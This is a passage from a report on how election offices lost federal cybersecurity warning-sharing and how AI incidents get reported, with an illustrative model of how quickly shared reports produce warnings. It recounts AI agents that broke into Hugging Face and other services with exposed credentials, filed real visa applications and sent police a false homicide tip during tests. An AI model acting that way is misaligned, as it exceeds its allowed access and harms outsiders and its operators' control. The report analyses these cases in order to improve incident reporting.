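The smaller exchange would still notice an attack on 50 offices but would almost always miss an attack on three. The true figures for 2026 are uncertain. Membership probably grew after 2020, and the members are not a random sample, because large offices are more likely to pay. A state member may also report on behalf of its counties. But offices do not notice or report every attack, so real exchanges do worse than the formula predicts in that respect.

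Geoff Hale, who led CISA's election security work until he lost the job in 2025, described the same loss to NOTUS. He asked whether Virginia could learn which indicators to block if something happened in New Jersey. Sharing might not stop every attack, he said, but "it stops an attack from getting much bigger".

Informal phone calls can replace some of this. A secretary of state who calls ten colleagues will quickly learn whether they have all received the same bomb threat. Calls work less well for sharing a list of internet addresses. They also depend on personal contacts, and state officials and the heads of large offices have the most.

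### Why officials stopped telling CISA things

In 2017, state officials worried that an agency offering help would end up giving them orders. Denise Merrill of Connecticut, who led the secretaries of state at the time, came to value the partnership and thinks it may take generations to rebuild. By 2026, many officials also worried that the government would use what they told it against them.

They had some concrete reasons. The Justice Department went to court to get states' private voter registration data. The FBI raided an election office in Fulton County, Georgia, over the 2020 election. Mullin announced the CISA plan while threatening election officials who would not cooperate with the administration's methods of finding noncitizen voters. Such voters are extremely rare, according to research cited by the Associated Press.

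*This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* (Mannix and Clark, 2026) reports the most worrying episode for suppliers. A few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at DHS asked CISA to secretly obtain a voting machine, hack it and report the results, which would go to the White House. The request, described by two former administration officials, shocked CISA's staff, and nobody acted on it. Testing voting machines is ordinary security work when the manufacturer knows about it, but a secret test for a president who says the 2020 election was stolen could produce a list of weaknesses for political use.

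Three election technology companies told Votebeat that they had pulled back from sharing sensitive information with CISA. None would say so publicly, for fear of reprisals. Three companies is a small sample, and suppliers were reluctant to share weaknesses long before 2025. But they now have another reason for reluctance, which CISA cannot easily remove by promising confidentiality. The legal exemption from records requests, which reassured offices after 2017, prevents disclosure to outsiders, but these companies feared the government itself. In its September plan, CISA listed suppliers' inconsistent openness among the reasons local offices struggle to fix weaknesses.

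Matt Crane's change of mind is probably the best evidence that the distrust is more than party loyalty. In 2017 Crane was a Republican county clerk in Colorado who worried that the designation would go too far. CISA's leaders won him over by setting clear limits on what they would do, and he later worked for the agency as a contractor, helping counties use its services. He now heads Colorado's association of county clerks and discourages them from working with DHS. "I don't trust that they're going to keep it confidential," he told NPR in the report that LAist carried.

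Kammi Foote, an election official in Inyo County, California, asked colleagues in Colorado for reassurance before letting federal staff examine her systems in 2018. An official who sought the same reassurance in 2026 might well have heard that it was a bad idea. Distrust of the programme can spread from clerk to clerk, as trust in it did.

### Arizona keeps an attack from CISA

In 2025 somebody hacked the Arizona secretary of state's online portal for candidates. The office contacted the National Guard and the Arizona Counter Terrorism Information Center, a state body that has contact with federal agencies. It left CISA out as much as possible, according to *America's cybersecurity defenses are cracking*. Adrian Fontes, the secretary of state and a Democrat, said it would be foolish to give sensitive information to "an agency that's been gutted and politicized".

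In 2025 a state official tried to keep an attack secret from CISA, the federal agency responsible for warning everyone else. The harm is similar to that in 2016, when the federal government knew about attacks and did not tell the state officials who needed to know. If another state uses the same software for its own candidates, its technicians would want to know how the attacker got in, and CISA was the agency most likely to have told them.

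Fontes's caution is understandable, but its effect depended on what the counter-terrorism centre did with the report. A state centre with federal contacts could have passed the technical details to other states without naming Arizona. The public accounts don't show whether it did.

A year later, Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*). The two decisions are consistent, because an office can refuse to describe its weaknesses and still accept help that reveals little about the office. Ryan Macias, an election security expert who has worked for CISA as a contractor, expects more states to do this. They might accept a single scan or a building inspection, as companies in other critical sectors do, without sharing their vulnerabilities widely.

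That arrangement would protect the individual office reasonably well but do much less for the others, because an exchange depends on the information its members share. Pamela Smith, the president of Verified Voting, a nonpartisan group that works with election officials, made a similar point in NBC News' *Less staff, even less trust*. If the government leaves states to fend for themselves, she said, "I don't think you can expect that people will share".

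Lux thinks that election offices will eventually invite the federal government back but keep it at a distance. He suggested that another body might do better than CISA, such as the Election Assistance Commission, whose commissioners come from both parties. A bipartisan board might make officials less afraid that one party would misuse their reports. The commission is a small agency, though, and would need the staff and access to intelligence that CISA had.

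### CISA's account, and West Virginia's

CISA rejects much of this. Its spokesman told Votebeat that the agency had "refocused on its core mission" and was communicating with state and local partners, and that under President Biden it had exceeded its legal authority with "electioneering and censorship". The last charge refers at least partly to CISA passing reports of false claims to social media companies. Nick Andersen, the acting director, said CISA still offered election officials free help on request, including threat information, technical expertise and scanning for weaknesses.

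Some Republican officials were content. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, told NOTUS he had "the utmost confidence" in the administration's ability to deal with attackers, though he also said people tried to hack into the state's files every day. Warner of West Virginia said some of CISA's help had continued without a break, including free security reviews of the state's public websites. He agreed that the agency had cut back, and said he saw it "as a resource and not as a service provider".

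Warner's experience is compatible with the complaints from other states. Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that live exercises and test break-ins had not been available before the midterms. Reviews of public websites take little staff time because software can do most of the work. Live exercises and test break-ins need experienced people for days or weeks, and CISA had lost about 1,000 employees. It may have been able to keep only the services that needed little staff time. CISA already had trouble delivering the more labor-intensive ones in 2018 and 2019, when it had more staff.

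CISA's September plan nevertheless listed test break-ins among the services available to offices, along with exercise packages they could run themselves. The plan came out 40 days before the election, so even an office that read it that day could reasonably hope for little more than a scan.

CISA could have settled part of the argument by publishing how many election offices it had served since January 2025. GAO published such figures for 2018 and 2019. CISA's spokesman did not immediately answer when Votebeat asked which services the agency still provided, and the agency gave no figure when NPR asked about the number of jurisdictions. Without those numbers, it is unclear whether services "available on request" have reached hundreds of offices or hardly any.

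Both Republican and Democratic officials said that CISA had let them down. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, said that CISA had given the state "another set of eyes". He and several other secretaries of state also said they were confident that their states were ready. They had a reason to say so, since no election official wants to tell voters a month before an election that it is insecure.

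### The third of November 2026

The day before the midterms, The New York Times reported that CISA would be "largely absent", according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Two years earlier, the agency had run a war room and briefed reporters every few hours.

Huseman (2026) reported in *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* that voting went well, with mostly ordinary problems. Floods and storms closed a handful of polling places, administrative mistakes caused trouble in Milwaukee and in Leavenworth County, Kansas, and a programming error disrupted the count in Westchester County, New York. Bomb threats forced evacuations at schools in the Toledo area and interrupted voting there, according to KOA's *Bomb Threats Reported At Elementary School Polling Stations In Ohio* (2026).

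DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* that an election security center had reported limited threats that day. Equipment problems in New York and Florida set off unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. That night, DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* that one office had reported failed attempts to hack its services, and that a state had seen five spikes in traffic to the web page where voters look up ballot drop boxes. By 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, analysts had received no reports of a foreign influence operation.

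The five spikes show why a hub is useful. A spike in traffic could come from an attacker trying to overload the page or from thousands of voters looking for a drop box before the polls closed. The state's technicians can study where the traffic came from, but the quickest check is to ask whether other states' pages had spikes in the same minutes.

### Why a quiet day cannot settle the question

The number of attacks that a national exchange hears about depends on how many there are, how many of them the targets notice, and how many of those the targets report:

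reports = attacks × share noticed × share reported

In the 2024 election, members made about 50 reports in the Center for Internet Security's situation room. If attackers had been just as active in 2026 but four fifths of the members who reported in 2024 had left the exchange, the room would have received about 10 reports. It would also have received about 10 if every member had stayed and attacks had fallen by four fifths. The count alone is not enough to determine whether there were fewer attacks or fewer members reporting them. "No reports" by 9:30 p.m. is ambiguous in the same way, especially after the FBI closed the task force that used to look for such operations and tell the states.

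Much of the relief on the day was also about the administration, which officials had feared for months would send agents to polling places or seize ballots. Huseman reports that it did neither and that courts had blocked several of its plans. This is good news, but it is little evidence about the threat from hackers.

Finding intruders also takes time. Illinois needed almost three weeks in 2016, and DHS notified Florida's counties about the Russian emails seven months after they arrived. With Florida's delay, a county that opened such an email in November 2026 would hear about it in June 2027. An intruder who only copies records does not disrupt voting. CISA said in its September plan that attackers had breached the statewide voter database in at least 20 states over the past decade. The Senate committee's 2019 report confirmed only one such breach, in Illinois, so either the others came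 later or the committee missed them.

There are reasons to think the quiet was real. States had spent years improving their defences, and they did not lose their paper ballots, .gov addresses or login codes when a grant ended in 2025. Simon told NOTUS that "we are not in 2016". Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026) credited planning, professional staff and paper ballots. All of these would work without a national hub, at least for a while.

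If existing machines and habits explain the quiet, the effects of removing the hub may take years to appear, as these wear out and people leave. Each new clerk will now start without a federal adviser to call, and probably without knowing that the EI-ISAC exists. Offices lost the fastest warnings first and will probably keep the working practices, which took years to spread, the longest. The November 2026 election, less than two years after the cuts, came too early to show the loss of those practices, and there were too few reports to measure the loss of the warnings.

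Better evidence could still be gathered. States could search their logs for the addresses used in the failed attacks that offices reported, as they did after the Illinois breach in 2016. Researchers could also compare states that bought EI-ISAC membership for all their offices with states that bought none, a kind of comparison nobody made after 2018. The states would have to agree to publish the results, or at least share them with one another.

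## Who must report an AI incident, and to whom

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that its own models were responsible and had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability.

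The two companies worked this out by contacting each other, and OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell anyone. Since then, officials and companies have proposed several new ways to report AI incidents, mostly for the developers of the most advanced models.

### What each company knew in July

The dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from the technical report that OpenAI published later.

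| July 2026 | Who learned or told what |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | OpenAI's models break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face tells the public, having already reported the intrusion to law enforcement |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is safe |
| 19 | An alert shows OpenAI's staff unexpected behaviour by its models, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
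| 20 | OpenAI's staff find Hugging Face login credentials in their investigation and get in touch. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them after its own break-in |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe, without knowing that its own models were behind the break-in there. Hugging Face knew about the break-in but could not shut down its source, which OpenAI could have done. The companies found the connection by matching traces, much as 20 states did with the Illinois addresses in 2016. This took only a day because both companies had kept records and had staff who could read them.

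On the first day, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and to check their accounts for unusual activity. Users could do both without knowing who the attacker was. The company also recommended keeping a capable AI model ready on one's own machines, which few clinics or counties could do. During its investigation, commercial AI services had refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

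OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it had noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the models' behaviour over 18 days. The groups agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, so outsiders can't say how much earlier a warning was possible.

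By late July, OpenAI had found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The company wrote that it was notifying the owners of such services directly (OpenAI, 2026). Those owners depended on OpenAI to identify them and decide to notify them.

### State laws for the largest developers

Three American states have passed laws that require companies to report serious AI incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). All three laws put this duty on developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems. A county that buys a chatbot built on such a model has no duty to report under these laws, and neither does the vendor, unless it also trained the model.

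The three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The lowest threshold is bodily injury, for example after somebody steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The highest is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

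Arnold and Llerena say the law arguably did not require a report on the July break-in, although it looks like the sort of event the fourth category exists for. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means available to finish the task. One intrusion with limited financial damage is also far from a catastrophe. Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, and SB 53 did not cover those either. OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

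The fourth category also requires a developer to decide whether its model was deceptive, and whether a catastrophe has become more likely, before it knows whether it must report. A report ought to help answer those questions. A narrow duty also makes it hard to tell whether the state has received no reports because nothing met the threshold or because somebody did not file. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

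The incidents that small deployers are likely to have are much further from the threshold. If an AI tool that sorts patients by urgency puts someone with a heart attack at the back of the queue and the patient dies, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it and only one person died. A chatbot that gave 10,000 voters the wrong polling date would also fall far short of the threshold.

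California gives developers 15 days to report a reportable incident, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, and New York will give them 72 hours. The report needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary. California's SB 53 requires the developer to tell the state, but not the organisation its model harmed or the customers who use the same model. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised annual summary. That will help legislators, but a clinic could wait many months to read about a fault in a tool it uses.

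Large developers also send California a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes both this reporting and the state's work with the MS-ISAC, the exchange for state and local governments. So the office that receives reports about AI already has a route to counties but little to send them. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict how far states may share what developers tell them about internal use.

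### Europe's rules and their new dates

The European Union's AI Act requires both the providers of "high-risk" AI systems and the people who use them, called deployers, to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a public benefit. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the national authority that supervises the product. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate and report to the authority.

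A serious incident is an event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A single patient's death would count, though it would not under the three state laws. For AI that is itself a medical device, most reports would fall under the separate rules for medical devices.

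The provider normally has up to 15 days to report an incident, 10 if somebody has died, and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The 15 days can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a clinic that waits a week before calling the provider may use up half of the provider's time. Even before anyone is hurt, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the system.

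These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other safety laws already regulate.

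Warnings to other users will also depend mainly on the provider. National authorities must notify the European Commission of serious incidents, but the Act does not require them to alert every clinic with the same product. The provider must inform deployers when it corrects, withdraws or recalls a system that breaks the rules. An American county might benefit eventually, because the Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision.

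### Channels open to anyone

Several voluntary channels already accept reports or collect them from the news, and a small deployer can use some of them today.

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, takes submissions from anyone. Its editors group them by incident and publish them with links to the original articles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news stories about AI incidents. Anyone can search either one. Both rely heavily on journalists, who are unlikely to report that a clinic's software put a wrong dose in a patient's notes if a nurse caught the mistake. A clinic also has to search them itself, because neither has a record of which AI tools the clinic uses.

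MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government, set up an incident-sharing scheme in 2024 that works more like the EI-ISAC. Organisations submit reports in confidence, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing the reports with members. The scheme grew out of MITRE's work on attacks against AI systems, so it is better suited to reports that someone has tampered with a county's chatbot than to reports of the chatbot's ordinary errors.

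CISA published a playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. It is for members of the agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments, and it explains how to report, which legal protections apply and what CISA will do with a report. Other organisations can apply to join the collaborative. But CISA has shrunk since then, and some election officials no longer trust it with sensitive information.

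The newest proposal comes from industry. On 4 August 2026, a group of more than 120 organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and affected organisations would be notified promptly. Analysts would look for causes across the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, the monitoring and the people who ran it. SAFE might then publish tests, recommended settings and rules for detecting similar failures.

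SAFE would therefore give other users the cause as well as the remedy, unlike the EI-ISAC's alerts. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that this is necessary because failures by agents often leave "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". An indicator would be useless in such cases. But SAFE was still a draft in August, with a public request for proposals on how to run it. Its backers want independent governance so that no single supplier can control its findings, which matters because many of the reports would be about the members' own products.

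### Washington's many plans

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to pass AI security warnings between companies and the government. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry. Seven months later, CISA's Nick Andersen said the plan for the centre was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He gave no launch date and said the government did not want to duplicate what companies already had.

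The centre probably had not opened by the autumn of 2026 either. In August the Linux Foundation, which supports SAFE, wrote that no widely adopted framework existed for sharing information about AI failures in confidence. In October the White House asked an official to design a reporting system from scratch, which it probably would not have done if a working one existed.

A narrower body started sooner, after President Trump ordered agencies in June 2026 to create a clearing house for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, according to ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The White House announced the resulting group in July. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that it brings AI developers together with operators of essential services to share software weaknesses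 that AI models have found and avoid duplicating work. Hospitals rely on the software that officials want to protect, so they may benefit when a supplier fixes a flaw. But the group will not necessarily hear about flaws in the AI models themselves.

The order also told the budget office to look for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Any money it finds would go to applicants developing the tools, and small offices would still have to pay someone to install the fixes.

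The "Super Intelligence Force", Trump's AI task force, has had the most attention. Trump announced it on 4 October, chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, and said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that CISA had no visible role in it. CISA has the most practice at sending warnings to county offices, and secrecy was one of the reasons warnings stalled in 2016, so an intelligence chief is a slightly worrying choice to lead a body that would need to share them.

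Within a week the force had its first case. On 8 October Anthropic, another leading AI developer, told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website instead of filling in a practice form. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the force then called disclosure a national security obligation for all AI companies but specified no penalties. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force started a 120-day period, ending in February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. It also gave Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of building the reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders warned companies against "delayed notification", but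 that new laws or rules were not discussed at the meeting.

The task force also set up three subcommittees, including one for incident reporting and response. On 12 November it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). It also discussed standards for developers to report safety incidents. Neither discussion had produced a rule.

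On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for developers who train and test advanced agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes their central idea, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed, so the visa applications and the July break-in would probably both qualify. The agencies also opened channels for reporting near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents.

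The definition solves much of the problem with SB 53, since a developer does not have to prove deception or a risk of catastrophe. But the practices are voluntary and cover training and testing. They also exclude cases caused mainly by an outsider's instructions, such as a malicious email that tricks a county's AI assistant into sending out voters' details. For a small deployer, such cases may well be more likely than the ones the practices cover.

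A case from Philadelphia shows that a reporting deadline can do little by itself. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the city's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Anthropic could have met a 15-day limit that started on the day of discovery, and the police would still have heard more than two months late. The police had received the tip but had no reason to suspect that an AI had written it.

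### Legal protection for those who share

A company's lawyers may advise it to keep quiet about an incident even when its engineers want to talk. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff could learn from a candid report what the company knew and when. Two federal arrangements have eased this worry, but one has lost its protection and the other is about to expire.

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council gave companies a protected place to discuss threats with the government and one another. The Department of Homeland Security dismantled it in 2025 and 15 months later created a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience. The successor's charter omits the council's liability protections, according to *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, published by Health-ISAC, the health sector's information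 exchange. Health-ISAC's security chief, Errol Weiss, said companies had relied on those protections to speak candidly about their vulnerabilities.

The 2015 Sharing Act lets companies and local governments share indicators and defensive measures with one another or with the federal government, and protects them from being sued for it. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials in July, they were doing the kind of sharing the Act is meant to encourage. The law has an expiry date, and Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension, part of a stopgap spending bill, runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

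Congress had not renewed the Act by 23 November. Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and utilities were among the industries asking for protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Congress was still working on the defence bill on 3 December, so a third lapse was possible (The Washington Sun, 2026).

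A long-term renewal is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul has accused CISA of censorship for years, so the dispute over reporting false election claims to social media companies is probably part of the reason that a law about malicious internet addresses may expire.

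A lapse would not make sharing illegal, but cautious lawyers would want to review each exchange, and that could delay a warning until it is no longer useful. Renewal would do little for many AI incidents anyway. Hidden instructions that hijack an AI assistant probably count as a cyber threat, so the Act would cover a warning about them. But a medical tool that confuses two drugs is not a cyber threat, so a clinic that warned others about it would have to rely on other laws for protection.

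### What a clinic or a county must do, and would hear

| Channel | Who reports | Deadline | What other users hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | A yearly anonymised summary |
| New York's and Illinois's laws, from 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours in New York | Little directly, since reports go to the state |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers to providers, providers to authorities | Immediately for deployers, usually up to 15 days for providers | Notice if the provider corrects or recalls the product |
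| Federal practices of October 2026 | Developers of advanced agents, voluntarily | None binding | No regular warnings so far |
| MITRE's scheme | Any organisation, voluntarily | None | Anonymised reports, for members |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, voluntarily | None | Everything published, if they search |
| SAFE, planned | Members, voluntarily | Undecided | Tests, settings and guidance |

Suppose an American clinic uses an AI tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The tool records ten times the right dose, and a nurse notices before the patient takes it. None of the three state laws requires the clinic to do anything, and neither does any federal AI law. If the tool had exposed patients' records, medical privacy law would require the clinic to tell the patients and the supplier to tell the clinic. If the tool counted as a medical device and a patient had died, a hospital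 would have to tell the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration within ten working days, but a doctor's office would not.

The clinic will probably phone the supplier, which can decide whether the error is a one-off or affects all its customers, and whether to tell them. If another clinic had the same error the week before, this one would hear of it only from the supplier, from a journalist or by luck. A European clinic will be somewhat better off once the postponed rules apply, provided its tool counts as high-risk. Although a near miss is not a serious incident, the clinic would have to report the risk to the authority and stop using the tool.

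A county election office has slightly more guidance, because it already takes part in sharing security warnings. If somebody uses AI to break into its network, that is also a cyberattack, and state law may require the county to report it, as Illinois law did in 2016. The county can tell its state, the FBI, CISA or, if it has paid, the EI-ISAC. But if the chatbot on its website gives voters the wrong deadline with no attacker involved, the county has no obvious place to report it beyond the supplier and the state election office, and another county with the same chatbot would have to find the mistake for itself.

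If a developer's own model attacks a county by accident, the county is in the same position as the Philadelphia police and will learn who was responsible when the developer finds out and calls. The call should go to someone who knows what to do with it, because the warnings of 2016 often didn't reach such a person. Neither SB 53 nor the force's October statement specifies whom a developer should call in a county.

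## How small deployers could share AI incidents

Like a township clerk, a clinic that uses an AI tool to draft consultation notes has few technical staff, buys from a supplier that serves many similar places, and would rather not advertise its mistakes. Small deployers can therefore learn from how election offices have shared warnings since 2016, although AI faults are in most ways harder to share than news of hacking, and in one way easier.

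### How far the comparison with elections holds

Small AI deployers most resemble election offices in their staffing. Many local governments have fewer than five people working on cybersecurity, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). An office that small probably has nobody whose job is to check an AI tool's output.

Fear of blame can also discourage small AI deployers from reporting incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and finds that fear of reprisal is one of the main reasons people don't report, and that this fear persists even when the system is anonymous.

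The main reason for small deployers to share incidents is that they have suppliers in common. When Russian intelligence broke into VR Systems in 2016, every county that used its software had a reason to check its own computers. A fault in an AI note-taking tool likewise concerns every clinic that has bought it.

Unlike election offices, small AI deployers can be competitors. Two clinics in the same town compete for patients, and neither wants the other to know that its software confused two drugs.

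Small deployers also work in many fields. Election offices all do roughly the same job, so one warning can suit most of them. A single fault in speech recognition might put a wrong dose in a clinic's notes, a wrong name in a court transcript and a wrong mark in a school record. The people who spot these errors might describe them so differently that nobody connects them.

Election offices also rehearse for the same election day and watch for trouble on it together. The nearest equivalent for small deployers is a provider's model update, which reaches every customer at once. A county could ask its chatbot the same ten questions about deadlines and polling places after each update. This would take a few minutes and would not depend on a voter noticing a wrong answer, but the provider would have to tell its customers about the update.

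A wrong dose leaves no indicator like the internet addresses that 20 states searched for in 2016. The best substitute is a record of what the AI tool wrote and what a person then changed. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes a hospital system that collects these records and comments from staff who use an AI scribe, and gives feedback to the scribe's maker and guidelines to its own clinicians. For agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. A small clinic can't do much of this itself, so it would have to require its supplier to keep the records.

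AI providers often host the model for all their customers, which could help small deployers. A provider could in principle search all its customers' records for a particular mistake in an afternoon, whereas nobody in election security could inspect every office at once.

In practice, providers miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors would probably do worse at catching a wrong dose in a clinical note, because the note would look much like a correct one. The company that sells the note-taking tool may also rent its model from another company, and the clinic may forbid both from reading its notes. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see all the signs of harm.

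### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is a guide to which parts of a reporting system matter most. Suppose one fault in a note-taking tool keeps causing errors in different clinics, and analysts send a warning once they have k matching reports. An error leads to a matching report only if three things happen:

- someone at the clinic notices it, with probability d
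- the clinic reports it, with probability r
- the analysts recognise that it is the same fault as in the other reports, with probability m.

The chance of all three is d × r × m, so the average number of errors before the warning is

k / (d × r × m)

Suppose the analysts need three reports to issue a warning, clinics notice half of the errors, and the analysts match related reports perfectly. If clinics report 5% of the errors they notice, about 120 errors occur on average before the warning, and there is roughly a one in eight chance that more than 200 do. If clinics report half of the errors they notice, the average is about 12.

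The number of errors needed for a warning does not depend on how many clinics use the tool. If each clinic has one error a year, 1,000 clinics reach 120 errors in about six weeks, while 100 clinics take more than 14 months. A popular tool gets its warning sooner, but just as many patients are exposed before it arrives.

Real reporting rates vary widely. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had a problem with a product. They told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. If small deployers behaved the same way, the analysts would need about 60 errors if they worked for the government and about seven if they worked for the supplier. The FAA, which regulates American aviation, receives reports of an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, but pilots can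 hardly fail to notice these collisions and nobody blames them for them.

How often clinics notice AI errors is harder to measure. ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Many of these managers may not use the tools themselves, which would explain some of the uncertainty. Still, with more than a third unsure, it may be optimistic to assume that clinics notice half of the errors.

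Matching depends on how people write their reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough to contain many reports each, so that outsiders can't identify who reported. This protects clinics but makes it harder to recognise a particular fault. The tradeoff can still be worthwhile. If broad categories raised reporting from 5% to 25% and cut successful matches from 100% to 40%, the warning would come after 60 errors instead of 120. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsettled the related question of whether the same failure in many deployments should count as one incident or many.

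The calculation also shows how few reports a system would get if it collected only serious cases. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. With those proportions, a system that accepted only cases of major harm would get its third report after more than 300 incidents, even if everyone noticed and reported everything. Most AI incident laws have this kind of threshold.

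### After the warning

Errors continue until the provider fixes the fault. If c errors occur each week, the provider needs T weeks, and the warning reaches a share w of clinics, which all manage to work around the fault, then another

c × T × (1 − w)

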